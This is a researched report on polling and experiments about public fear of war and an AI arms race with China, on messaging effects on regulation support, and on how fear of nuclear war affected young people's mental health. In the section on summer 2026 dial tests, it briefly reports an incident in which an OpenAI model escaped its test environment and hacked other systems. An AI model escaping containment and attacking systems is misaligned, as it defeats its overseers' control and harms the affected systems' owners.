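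These numbers are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Suppose someone thinks there is a 2 percent chance of a world war each year. Over 40 years the chance is about 55 percent, so this person would have told Pew in 2010 that a war was likely. Over four years it is about 8 percent, so the same person would tell Emerson that a war was unlikely.

On this reasoning, Emerson's 75 percent is by far the most alarming figure, but the way a pollster asks seems to affect the answers even more than the period does. In March 2025, 55 percent of the voters Emerson surveyed thought a world war was likely within four years. Two months later, YouGov asked Americans about a period of five to ten years, and only 45 percent thought it likely, according to Global News' *World War III imminent, many Americans and Europeans fear*. A war should seem more likely over a longer period. Emerson's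 two answers add up to 100 percent, which suggests that people couldn't say they were unsure. Emerson also surveyed only likely voters.

Emerson's group also includes voters as old as 49, so it is hardly a youth sample. These younger American voters expect a world war more often than those over 50, 54 percent of whom thought one was likely. We can't tell from it what 20-year-olds think, let alone 15-year-olds.

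In Britain, by contrast, people aged 18 to 24 were the only age group without a majority expecting a world war, though more of them thought it likely than unlikely. So the young don't always expect war more than the old do.

The Red Cross survey shows that expecting a war is also different from worrying about one. Ipsos interviewed 16,288 people for it between June and October 2019, roughly half of them in places at war. More than half thought a nuclear attack was more likely than not in the next ten years. Yet when they chose their main concerns from a list of 12 issues, nuclear weapons came last, at 24 percent. Corruption came first at 54 percent and unemployment second at 52 percent, while 45 percent chose war and armed conflict. Most of these people were Millennials, who are now in their late twenties to early forties, so the survey is best read as a record of what young people thought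 in 2019.

The Harvard poll is the clearest recent measure of worry about war among young Americans. It surveyed 2,018 people aged 18 to 29 between 26 March and 3 April 2026, about a month after the attack on Iran. Seventy-two percent called it a serious concern that the conflict could grow into a much larger war, and half called it very serious. When asked which national issue concerned them most, 17 percent named war, the military or Iran, second only to economic issues at 28 percent.

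Far fewer, 16 percent, said American military action against Iran put them at a lot of personal risk, while 50 percent said the same of rising prices. The 16 percent figure is realistic for people who live thousands of miles from the fighting and, despite the jokes about a draft, don't face one. Both "72 percent of young people fear a bigger war" and "few young people think this war threatens them personally" are fair descriptions of the same poll.

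### Age, generation and current events

Young adults may answer survey questions differently from older people for at least three reasons. They may hold views that come with being young and will change as they get older. They may have been shaped by experiences their generation grew up with, and will keep those views. Or they may be reacting to current events that affect them more than other people. A single survey can't separate these explanations, because everyone who is 20 in 2026 was also born around 2006.

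In Pew's 2010 poll, 68 percent of Millennials expected a world war, a larger share than in any other age group. Gen Z were still children then, so neither AI nor traits particular to Gen Z can have first made young Americans expect a world war. But by 2026 those Millennials were between 34 and 45, which put them in Emerson's under-50 group. That group's 75 percent could mean that young adults in every generation expect war, or that Millennials have never stopped expecting it.

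Current events clearly matter too. In Britain, the share of adults who expected a world war within ten years fell from 53 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025, then returned to 53 percent in March 2026. Neither ageing nor a new generation could cause a fall and a rise in two years. The war with Iran is an obvious explanation for the rise, but probably not the only one. In early February 2026, before the attack, a poll in five Western countries had already found many more people fearing for their security than a year earlier, according to Politis' *Politico Poll*.

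Views of China can also change fast. Among Gen Z adults, support for friendly cooperation with China rose from 38 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025. Support also rose among older generations, but by less. A conclusion in 2024 that young Americans had turned against China would have looked wrong within a year, and the claim in Jin and Kafura's title could become outdated too.

They also write that Gen Z "remained the least-concerned generation" about China, but their own numbers don't support this for 2020, when 50 percent of Gen Z adults saw China's rise as a critical threat, compared with 42 percent of Boomers in January of that year. The oldest members of Gen Z were only 23 then, so the sample probably included few of them and the figure may be unreliable. People who were 13 to 17 in 2020 now count as Gen Z adults, which may explain part of the fall from 50 to 34 percent.

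The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 42 percent in 2023. Concern rose by similar or larger amounts in older groups, so this looks like a reaction to events, most likely the arrival of ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2026, however, concern rose by another 13 points among under-30s, while it fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Something has been affecting young adults in particular. It is most likely worry about work, because a growing share expect AI to reduce jobs, but Pew didn't ask people why they were concerned.

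### Do young people connect AI with war?

No published poll of young people appears to name AI, or a race to build it, as a possible cause of a world war. The Red Cross came closest in 2019, when it asked young adults about drones and robots that humans don't control. Thirty-six percent thought such weapons would increase the number of civilian casualties, 32 percent thought they would reduce it, and 24 percent expected no difference. These answers are about how armies would use AI in a war already under way. Young adults were also divided on autonomous weapons, at least before the wars in Ukraine and Iran made drones familiar.

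In the Harvard poll, 67 percent of young people called cyberattacks from abroad a serious threat, the same share as for terrorist organisations and the highest for any threat listed. Some respondents may have been thinking of AI, but it wasn't one of the threats listed. AI is also missing from the published list of national issues that young people named as their greatest concern, even though that list includes several issues that only 1 percent chose.

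Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of American adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that even more worried about people using it to harm others. But "harm to others" covers fraud, bullying and crime as well as war, and the published summary doesn't report young adults' answers separately.

Separate polls show that many young Americans worry about AI and many worry about war, but not that they connect the two. According to Pew, 55 percent of Americans under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI, and according to Harvard, 72 percent call a larger war a serious concern. If both figures are right, at least 27 percent must have both worries, but they may worry about AI because of a job application and about war because of Iran.

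The surveys provide strong evidence that young American adults fear what AI will do to jobs and learning, and that many of them worried about a wider war in the spring of 2026. They also show that young adults are less alarmed about China than older Americans and less eager to lead the world in AI. The evidence on teenagers suggests they have milder versions of the same fears about AI, but very little of it covers war. It is reasonable to guess that some young people fear an AI war, given what a few of them wrote to Pew, but it is unknown how many do or whether talk of an arms race is the reason.

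A fairly inexpensive survey could show how many young people already have an AI war in mind and how many agree only once someone suggests it, by comparing their answers to two questions. The survey would need to include teenagers and first ask how they think a world war might start, without mentioning AI. It should then offer a list of possible causes in random order, including AI, territorial disputes, nuclear accidents and terrorism.

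## Does hearing about a race change what people want governments to do?

Suppose a poll finds that people who have heard a lot about an AI race with China want their government to spend more on military AI. Hearing about the race may have persuaded them. But people who already favour a strong army may also read more news about China, and older people may both follow the news more closely and want more defence spending. An ordinary poll can't fully separate these explanations, however many people it includes.

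A survey experiment can show whether hearing about a race changes what people want governments to do. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and everything else, including traits nobody thought to ask about. If the groups then answer the same question differently, and the gap is too large to be luck, the text caused it. The method is less good at showing how long the effect lasts, or what happens when people hear the same message for years along with replies to it.

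### Zhang and Dafoe's three messages

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the best-known experiment of this kind about an AI arms race. The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for it in 2018, and the Center for the Governance of AI published the results in 2019.

Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning. According to the text, the United States and China were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing more. Three other groups of about 500 each read one further message:

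- The nationalist message gave the view of some military and technology leaders that the government should invest much more to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior US security official described a Chinese "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- The war-risk message warned that the two countries might rush out military AI they didn't fully understand, and that accidents could escalate to nuclear weapons. It ended with Elon Musk's remark about a third world war.
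- The common-humanity message repeated that warning word for word but ended with Stephen Hawking. He said AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers could create AI for the good of the world.

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

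| Message after the arms race text | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate with China: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Risk of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the war-risk message had an effect that Zhang and Dafoe could distinguish from chance, and only on the first statement. Agreement with more military investment fell by about three percentage points, from 49 percent, and disagreement rose by six. Zhang and Dafoe report that the message decreased agreement by 27 percent, which is easy to misread as a fall of 27 percentage points.

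The 27 percent is the drop in the average score, with answers scored by Zhang and Dafoe from −2 for "strongly disagree" to +2 for "strongly agree". Calculated from their tables, the average was about 0.61 in the control group and 0.45 in the war-risk group. This difference of about a sixth of a point, on a scale with a four-point range, comes to 27 percent only because the control group's average was fairly close to zero. If that average had been 1.2, the same drop would have been about 14 percent.

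Even this small effect may not be reliable. The common-humanity group read the same warning about accidents and nuclear escalation, and its support for military AI didn't fall. Perhaps Musk's mention of a world war made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending cancelled out the warning. The effect could also be due to chance. Testing three messages on two statements makes six comparisons, and even if no message had any effect, at least one comparison would look "significant" about a quarter of the time. Zhang and Dafoe registered their analysis in advance, which stops researchers from hunting for a result afterwards but doesn't remove this problem.

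The war-risk message didn't clearly increase support for cooperation either. Many respondents saw no conflict between wanting more military AI and wanting to work with China. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between the two sets of answers was −0.05, so support for one policy barely predicted support for the other. In the war-risk group it was −0.12, still very weak.

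The experiment's biggest gap is that the control group also read about the arms race. Zhang and Dafoe measured the effect of adding a warning or an appeal to the race story, not the effect of the story itself. Some of the 49 percent in the control group may have wanted more military AI because they had just read that a race was beginning. Testing this would have required a fifth group that read nothing about a race. The same gap may explain why the nationalist message had so little effect, since everyone already knew that China was investing billions.

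### Telling people that others are building the weapons

*AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025), a later American study with 2,500 respondents, came closer to the missing comparison. Learning that other countries are already developing lethal autonomous weapons increased support for such weapons, whether those countries were rivals or allies. This information had no effect on support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield.

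DiGiuseppe and his colleagues conclude that concern for security can override opposition to weapons people would otherwise consider taboo. That fits the result for rivals better than the result for allies, because few Americans would feel threatened by a British or Japanese weapon. People may also assume that a weapon their allies are building must be useful or acceptable.

An earlier study had a similar result. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, reports that public support for autonomous weapons rose when researchers presented them as more necessary. Claiming that a rival already has a weapon is one of the simplest ways to make it seem necessary.

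These results don't contradict Zhang and Dafoe's. People seem to become more willing to build a weapon when they hear that others are building it, and perhaps slightly less willing when they hear that the competition could end in a nuclear war. A politician who wants more military AI therefore has a reason to talk about China's progress and leave out the risk of accidents. Neither experiment found that talk of competition reduced support for international cooperation.

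But "other countries are building this weapon" leaves out the race story's claim that losing would be disastrous, and it doesn't mention safety rules for companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment on proposed rules. The experiment varies whether a proposal would strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or companies would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally. It doesn't vary whether people hear about a race. No researchers seem to have published an experiment in which they told a random half of respondents that the United States is racing China and then asked everyone how strictly to regulate AI companies.

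Results from the United States may not hold elsewhere. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that existing experiments on autonomous weapons focus almost entirely on Americans. Many also describe attacks on terrorists, which may make approval look higher than it would be in a war between states.

### Safety or beating China?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on regulation comes from polls that put the race argument to voters. The polling company Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered American voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter regulation of AI even if it might mean the US losing its lead to China. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them wanted regulation than opposed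 it. Swartz doesn't give the exact percentages, so the majority could be narrow or large.

*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, seems to show the opposite. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate, from 0 to 10, how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI. Seventy-two percent gave at least a 6, and 37 percent gave a 10. RAND also asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, and 72 percent again chose 6 or higher. RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that AI was a contest the country had to win.

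RAND didn't ask people to give anything up for that lead, though. In a Change Research poll of 2,299 voters in March 2025, a majority wanted stricter rules even if American companies became less competitive, and a majority also wanted to keep the country's lead and slow down China's AI development. Many Americans probably hold both views. Someone who would rate American leadership at 9 and safety at 10 counts as a supporter of leadership in RAND's survey and of safety in Change Research's.

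RAND also found that people who knew more about AI applications cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. It suggests that many of them mainly want the United States to benefit from a promising technology. If so, someone who rates American leadership as highly important hasn't necessarily accepted the race story, and may want their country to be good at AI for the same reasons they want it to be good at medicine.

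The forced choice has its own weakness, because "giving up the lead" can mean very different things. A voter might accept an American lead of five months instead of six, but not permanent Chinese dominance. Voters who doubt that safety rules would slow companies down at all can also choose regulation without feeling they are giving anything up. A better poll would specify how much of the lead regulation would sacrifice, and vary that amount.

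### How the alternative changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, using questions it designed. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents the results as evidence that voters want binding rules. The institute published the full wording in *AI Toplines* (2026), so readers can check how the alternatives offered affected the answers.

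| Voters favoured | Over, or against | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI from America's enemies and keeping a strategic advantage | Giving AI developers freedom to innovate | 71% | 17% |
| More safety review of advanced AI | Helping American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Export controls on AI to China, Russia and other adversaries | Opposing the controls | 64% | 16% |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | Opposing the standards | 55% | 26% |

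If everyone answered both questions in the first two rows, at least 40 percent must have chosen both strategic advantage and safety review, even though the rows appear to show voters with different priorities. The two choices are easy to combine because the survey described safety review as protection against cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Voters who think of it that way don't have to choose between safety and national security.

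The second question began with a weak version of the race argument, which was that some leaders wanted to help American companies "stay ahead of foreign competitors". The safety option listed several frightening dangers, while the other option didn't mention any danger from falling behind. The 50-point gap would probably have been smaller if respondents had been told that China might use a lead in AI to defeat the United States in a war.

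The question about shared standards presented the race argument more fairly. Voters read that international agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". They still supported the standards by about two to one. Republicans supported them by a narrower margin, 49 percent to 33.

Republicans gave a different answer in a poll by Fox News (2026), which surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May. When asked to choose, six in ten Republicans preferred acting independently to coordinating with other countries. The AI Policy Institute let people support shared standards without rejecting independence, and compared the standards to aviation safety agreements. Some Republicans probably like the idea of common rules but still want Washington to have the final say.

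The Institute also measured support for government oversight in eight different ways, and found between 59 and 78 percent in favour. Support was lowest for testing AI models for national security risks, after voters had read that critics thought it could slow American AI development. It was highest for mandatory safety standards when the only alternative was no regulation. The Institute takes this as a sign that support survives changes in wording. The results give some support to that view, but the eight questions covered different policies, so the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of wording. The Institute says it tested some wordings on separate random groups, but the published results don't show separate group sizes for these eight questions.

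Support tends to be higher when a poll leaves out the objections. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before release. The summary of that question mentions neither China nor any cost. The AI Policy Institute's lower figures may reflect the objections in its questions, but the two polls also used different samples and described different kinds of review.

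The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations worried about AI, paid for a poll that found similar preferences. AI safeguards and copyright protection were more popular than the belief that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). Because people can agree with all of these positions, the poll shows which is most popular but not which they would give up.

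Younger voters are less committed to strict AI rules than voters overall. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred required review of advanced models to voluntary review, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Concern about the race is unlikely to explain the difference, since young adults care less than older people about American leadership in AI. They were also the least worried about AI in this survey, which may be a better explanation.

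None of these polls can show how many people the race argument persuaded. Suppose 80 percent of voters would have wanted strict rules without hearing about China, and 60 percent still wanted them afterwards. The argument would have changed the minds of a fifth of all voters, and a newspaper could still truthfully report that most people chose safety. Pollsters could easily measure the effect by leaving the argument out for a random half of the sample.

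### Message tests in the summer of 2026

Campaigners and their advisers often look for persuasive arguments with dial tests, a less formal method in which people listen to a message and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part. The research company Engagious ran dial tests in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), leaves out how many people took part and who paid for the tests.

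In July, participants heard warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious says the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and made future dangers seem plausible.

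The explanation is reasonable, since an event is harder to dismiss than a prediction from someone who sells AI. But Engagious also dropped the argument that AI makes people dumber, added one that AI is dehumanising, and admitted in the script that the risks sounded like science fiction. It didn't assign people to the two scripts at random either, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade.

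Conservatives worried more than liberals that other countries, especially China, would get hold of advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement. So some people who share the fears behind the race story would rather have a treaty that restrains both sides than a race.

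Engagious also tested a script that argued against regulation, and the script did badly. The arguments Engagious lists from it are that AI would bring better health, more food, a stronger economy and patient AI tutors for children. Engagious doesn't list one about beating China, so the tests don't show how safety messages would do against the race story.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that people become more concerned about AI when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that campaigns about human extinction have not led to lasting public action. If they are right, a warning about a world war might also have a limited effect on most people, as it did in Zhang and Dafoe's experiment.

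### Do people who fear AI want more military AI?

In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that seeing AI as dangerous was associated with support for its use by armies, the opposite of what they had expected. The research company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland.

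Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system was the least popular use in every country, though its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. People were more comfortable with AI that advised soldiers or did not kill anyone.

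Support for all six military uses of AI taken together was most strongly linked to seeing AI as beneficial. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI's benefits went with 0.45 points more support. A more favourable view of military force came next, at 0.17 points. Each extra point on a similar scale of AI's risks went with 0.10 points more support, although the researchers had expected it to go with less.

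This association is small. A person who gave AI's risks the highest possible score would be about 0.6 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person who gave them the lowest. For benefits, the difference would be 2.7 points.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. People who think AI is powerful and dangerous may conclude that their country can't afford to be without it if its rivals have it, as in a security dilemma. Or a high risk score may just mean that someone thinks AI is important and may therefore want the army to use it.

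Their survey can't show which explanation is right, because it questioned people only once and didn't vary what they heard. Fear might increase support for military AI, but people who already support it may also read more about it and come to see more risks. Following technology news may by itself raise both fear and support. Some people also tend to pick high numbers whatever the question, which can make unrelated attitudes seem linked. The researchers accounted for age, education, gender and several attitudes, but they didn't measure how much attention people paid to AI.

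The risk scale also has little to do with war. Its four statements were about unemployment, losing control over our lives, voter manipulation and threats to humanity's existence. A respondent worried about losing a job to AI who had never thought about an arms race could score high on it.

Jungherr and colleagues found no clear link between distrust of China and support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. This gives no support to the idea that fear of China makes people accept military AI. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were somewhat more supportive. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and they asked whether each power behaves responsibly in the world, not whether it is ahead in AI.

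Zhang and Dafoe's experiment is better evidence on cause and effect, because it randomly chose who read the warning about war. People who read it wanted slightly less military investment than those who didn't. The experiment took place in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot or seen AI-guided drones in the news, and nobody appears to have repeated it since.

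## Does talk of catastrophic war harm young people?

No published study appears to have tested whether messages about an AI war harm young people's mental health. The closest evidence comes from research on fear of nuclear war, most of it from the 1980s. That research shows how talk of catastrophe can affect people, but it may well overstate the effect of talk about an AI race. Nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, and the superpowers had thousands more ready to fire, whereas an AI war is a vaguer danger that many teenagers may never have pictured.

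Distress is also different from harm, which is lasting damage to someone's health or ability to manage daily life. Distress is an unpleasant feeling that may pass, and it can be a sensible response to bad news. A teenager who sleeps badly for a night after a frightening film is distressed, but has been harmed if they are still too anxious to study a year later.

### What teenagers told researchers in the early 1980s

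Between 1978 and 1980, the psychiatrists John Mack and William Beardslee gave questionnaires to 1,143 students in three American cities. Many were deeply uneasy about the future, and few had discussed nuclear war with their parents. Beardslee called this work preliminary in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (1986). He and Mack had not chosen the schools systematically, and they asked only about nuclear matters, so students could guess what the researchers were interested in.

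Later researchers mostly hid nuclear war among other subjects. Beardslee's review includes these surveys:

| Where and when | Who answered | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1976–1982 | At least 16,662 final-year students a year | Boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7% to 31% |
| California, 1983 | 913 students aged 11–19 | 58% were worried or very worried about nuclear war |
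| Finland, early 1980s | 6,851 people aged 12–18 | 81% named war as one of their three main fears |
| Toronto, 1984 | Over 1,000 students | 51% named war and peace among their three main worries |
| Sweden, early 1980s | 917 people aged 13–15 | 42% called nuclear war their greatest worry |

The Finnish figure is the most striking, because the teenagers named their fears without prompting. Twenty years earlier, Escalona (1964) had also avoided prompting children, asking them about the future in words that would not suggest war. Students in California instead rated a list of 20 worries, and nuclear war came third, after a parent's death and bad grades.

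These surveys leave little doubt that many teenagers were distressed. In Toronto, 8 percent of the teenagers surveyed felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day, and 16 percent had sought advice or counselling about it at school. But Beardslee found no study showing that the nuclear threat caused serious mental illness, and no large study had examined whether it did.

But the most worried Californian students scored better than their classmates on self-esteem and adjustment, and they were more hopeful that people could prevent a nuclear war. In Toronto, the students who felt fear every day also thought more about their own futures, while those who said they had no fear expressed the most helplessness. Worry probably didn't make anyone well adjusted, since confident teenagers may follow the news more closely and find more in it to worry about.

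### What the critics said

Political opponents of the researchers were scathing. Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* cites Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn, who argued that amateurs had carried out most of the surveys and that even the better ones combined shoddy methods with a political purpose. Crisis Magazine's *The Children Against Nukes* blamed the children's fear on the nuclear freeze movement. Worry did rise as that movement grew, but relations between the superpowers were also worsening, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the campaigners from that of the events they were campaigning about.

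The Harvard psychiatrist Robert Coles interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each, and another 200 about five times each, according to an opinion article in The Harvard Crimson (1984). He found real fear of the bomb among some well-off children, but Black children he knew in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about drugs, drink and a future without work. Coles complained that reporters and social scientists interviewed children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war and believed them when they said they were frightened.

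Beardslee replied that Coles hadn't explained how he chose the children. The large national survey also contradicts the idea that only privileged teenagers were gloomy. In 1982, 46 percent of black students and 34 percent of white students in their final year agreed that nuclear or biological annihilation would probably be everyone's fate within their lifetime. Students who weren't planning to go to college were also more pessimistic than those who were.

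Still, Coles was right that a questionnaire is a poor way to learn how much a worry matters to a child. When researchers asked 356 Chicago students a general question about the world's problems, only about a fifth mentioned nuclear war or nuclear energy. Mack himself urged caution about the findings and wanted more interviews.

### "The Day After"

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast "The Day After", a drama about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. About 100 million people watched. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that psychiatric and paediatric associations had warned of psychological side effects, and that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff to deal with them.

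*Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner, 1986) is based on telephone interviews, conducted the night after the broadcast, with a random sample of parents with children aged 3 to 18. Parents said the film had not upset their children very much overall. Older children were more upset than younger ones, as the researchers had predicted, because young children react mainly to what is on the screen, while teenagers understand what it means. But parents may not have known how their teenagers felt, since half the students in the Californian survey said they had never talked to their parents about nuclear war.

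*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) used a stronger design, surveying households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) summarises earlier results from the same two researchers. After the broadcast, people felt more hopeless about nuclear war and had less desire to survive one, whether or not they had seen the film.

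People who hadn't watched the film changed too, so the film itself can't be the whole explanation. Fiske points to the enormous publicity around it. World events may also have contributed, since the Soviet Union walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe three days after the broadcast.

Across dozens of studies of the film's effects, mostly on adults, Fiske found that people thought about nuclear war more for a few weeks and then went back to normal. Some were more worried for at least a fortnight. People's views on arms control and defence spending did not change. The widespread psychological harm that was predicted doesn't seem to have occurred, though Daniel and colleagues complain that hardly anyone looked for it systematically. The effects of one evening of television are also a poor guide to the possible effects of years of alarming posts.

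### The Finnish follow-up

Researchers have to question the same people twice, years apart, to find out whether fear comes before illness. Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues did this in Finland for *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (2004), and they knew of no earlier study that had.

In the weeks before the January 1991 Gulf War, 1,518 students at ten high schools, with an average age of nearly 17, filled in a questionnaire. One question was how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Just under half agreed to be contacted again, and in 1995 nearly all of those completed the General Health Questionnaire, a screening test that covers strain, sleeplessness, low mood and inability to cope. Poikolainen and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as a sign of a common mental disorder. They left out 23 people who had used mental health services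 by the end of 1991 and analysed 626.

| Feared nuclear war before the Gulf War | People | Scored 5 or more in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

The last column adjusts for general anxiety and for immature ways of coping with stress, such as denial. The odds ratio for weekly fear is 2.01, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.26 to 3.21, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true figure could be modest or large. The result for occasional fear could easily be due to chance.

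Doubling the odds less than doubles the risk. If 24 percent of the people who never feared nuclear war had a high score, doubling their odds would raise the share to about 39 percent, not 48. More than half of those who had feared nuclear war every week scored below the threshold five years later.

Poikolainen and colleagues say the fear may have caused the later problems or may have been a sign of an existing vulnerability. General anxiety predicted a high score much better than fear of nuclear war did, with an odds ratio of 4.48 between the most and least anxious groups. Teenagers who were already anxious may have worried about war because it dominated the news in January 1991.

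The researchers tested many other possible explanations, including social class, self-esteem, depressive mood, social support and bad events in the teenagers' lives. They argue that little confounding remains, because adjusting for these lowered the odds ratio only from 2.27 to 2.01. But that is weak evidence about things they didn't measure, such as mental illness in the family. They also didn't give the students the General Health Questionnaire the first time, so some of the "new" cases in 1995 may not have been new. Leaving out people who had sought treatment helps, but many unhappy teenagers never see a professional.

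Even if weekly fear did cause illness, the study doesn't show that alarming talk caused the fear, because it didn't measure what the teenagers had heard. The link is plausible, since Finnish teenagers got most of their information about nuclear war from the mass media.

### War news since 2022

In March 2022, the month after Russia invaded Ukraine, Hajek, Kretzler and König surveyed 3,091 adults for *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (2022). People who were more afraid of war were more likely to show signs of depression, with odds ratios of 1.25 for fear of conventional war and 1.22 for fear of nuclear war.

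*Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* covers a younger group, Czech university students. Nearly half worried that the war would lead to a nuclear accident, and nearly a quarter had started preparing, for example by storing food or looking up the nearest shelter. Students who feared nuclear war had more symptoms of depression and anxiety.

Both surveys questioned people only once, and depression may itself make war seem likelier.

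The Czech study also offers indirect evidence on doomscrolling, the habit of scrolling through bad news for longer than is good for you. Students who more often followed news of the war were more afraid of nuclear war, but the link was weak. Frightened people also look for news, so fear may have caused some of the news-following. Gallup asked young Americans whether AI made them anxious, but not whether they had trouble sleeping or working because of it.

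### Rubin's interviews

Gabriel Rubin, a professor of justice studies at Montclair State University, has conducted 104 long interviews with Gen Z Americans since autumn 2022. Most agreed that their generation sees the world as a scary place, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Gen Z Views World as "Scary Place"* (2025). They tended to think of situations as either safe or dangerous, with little in between. The list of main risks they named included school shootings, social media companies, discrimination, political division, mental illness and crime, but not war or AI.

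Some of these fears come from experience more than from talk. *Gen Z Risk Perceptions* (Rubin, 2023), a paper on the first 50 interviews, quotes a young woman who texted her mother to say goodbye during a five-hour lockdown at her school, after a student brought in a gun.

Rubin found his first interviewees through personal networks in the north-eastern United States, and 31 of the 50 were women, so the results may not apply to young Americans in general. He says his interviewees have become more cynical since 2022. That may be a real change, but he interviewed new people each time, and the later ones may have been gloomier to begin with.

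Many interviewees doubted that they could change anything. Rubin's most useful idea here is that this doubt made the world look more dangerous to them. An AI war would be an extreme case of this lack of control, since a 17-year-old has no say over what the armed forces of the United States or China buy.

### Do war memes help people cope?

After American forces bombed Iran in June 2025, *Digital mood swings* (2025), from the Gen Z newsletter The Up and Up, described the flood of World War III memes as "a way to process it all". The idea is appealing because a joke about the draft lets people admit they are afraid without having to be serious, and they can see from the replies that others feel the same.

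The newsletter also asked its young readers what they were discussing with friends. Their answers included "Jokes about the draft" and "Panic over the idea of being at war", but they don't show that joking reduced the panic or the reverse. A 24-year-old who had just joined the Army National Guard said they were concerned about being sent to fight, and memes were unlikely to ease that concern.

To test whether war memes help young people cope, researchers could randomly assign worried young people to see war memes, ordinary jokes or plain news, then measure their distress immediately and a week later. The ordinary jokes are needed for comparison because any funny video might cheer people up briefly. The test should also separate making memes from watching them. Someone who turns a fear into a joke is doing something with it, while someone who watches the joke may not have been thinking about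 the draft until then. Until somebody runs such a test, it is reasonable to guess that the memes help some people cope, and also that they keep reminding others of a war they would have forgotten.

### A threat with a remedy, and a threat without one

Health campaigners have for decades studied fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger in order to change people's behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, with about 27,000 people in total, and found that fear appeals work. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who saw the frightening message was more persuaded than about 61 percent of the comparison group. Messages worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was effective or that people could manage it. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

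"Backfire" here means that people moved away from the advice, so that result doesn't prove that scaring people is harmless, although it is sometimes taken that way. Only 71 of the 248 studies measured fear, and none of the pooled results was about distress. A message that persuaded people to get vaccinated but gave some of them nightmares would count as a success in the analysis.

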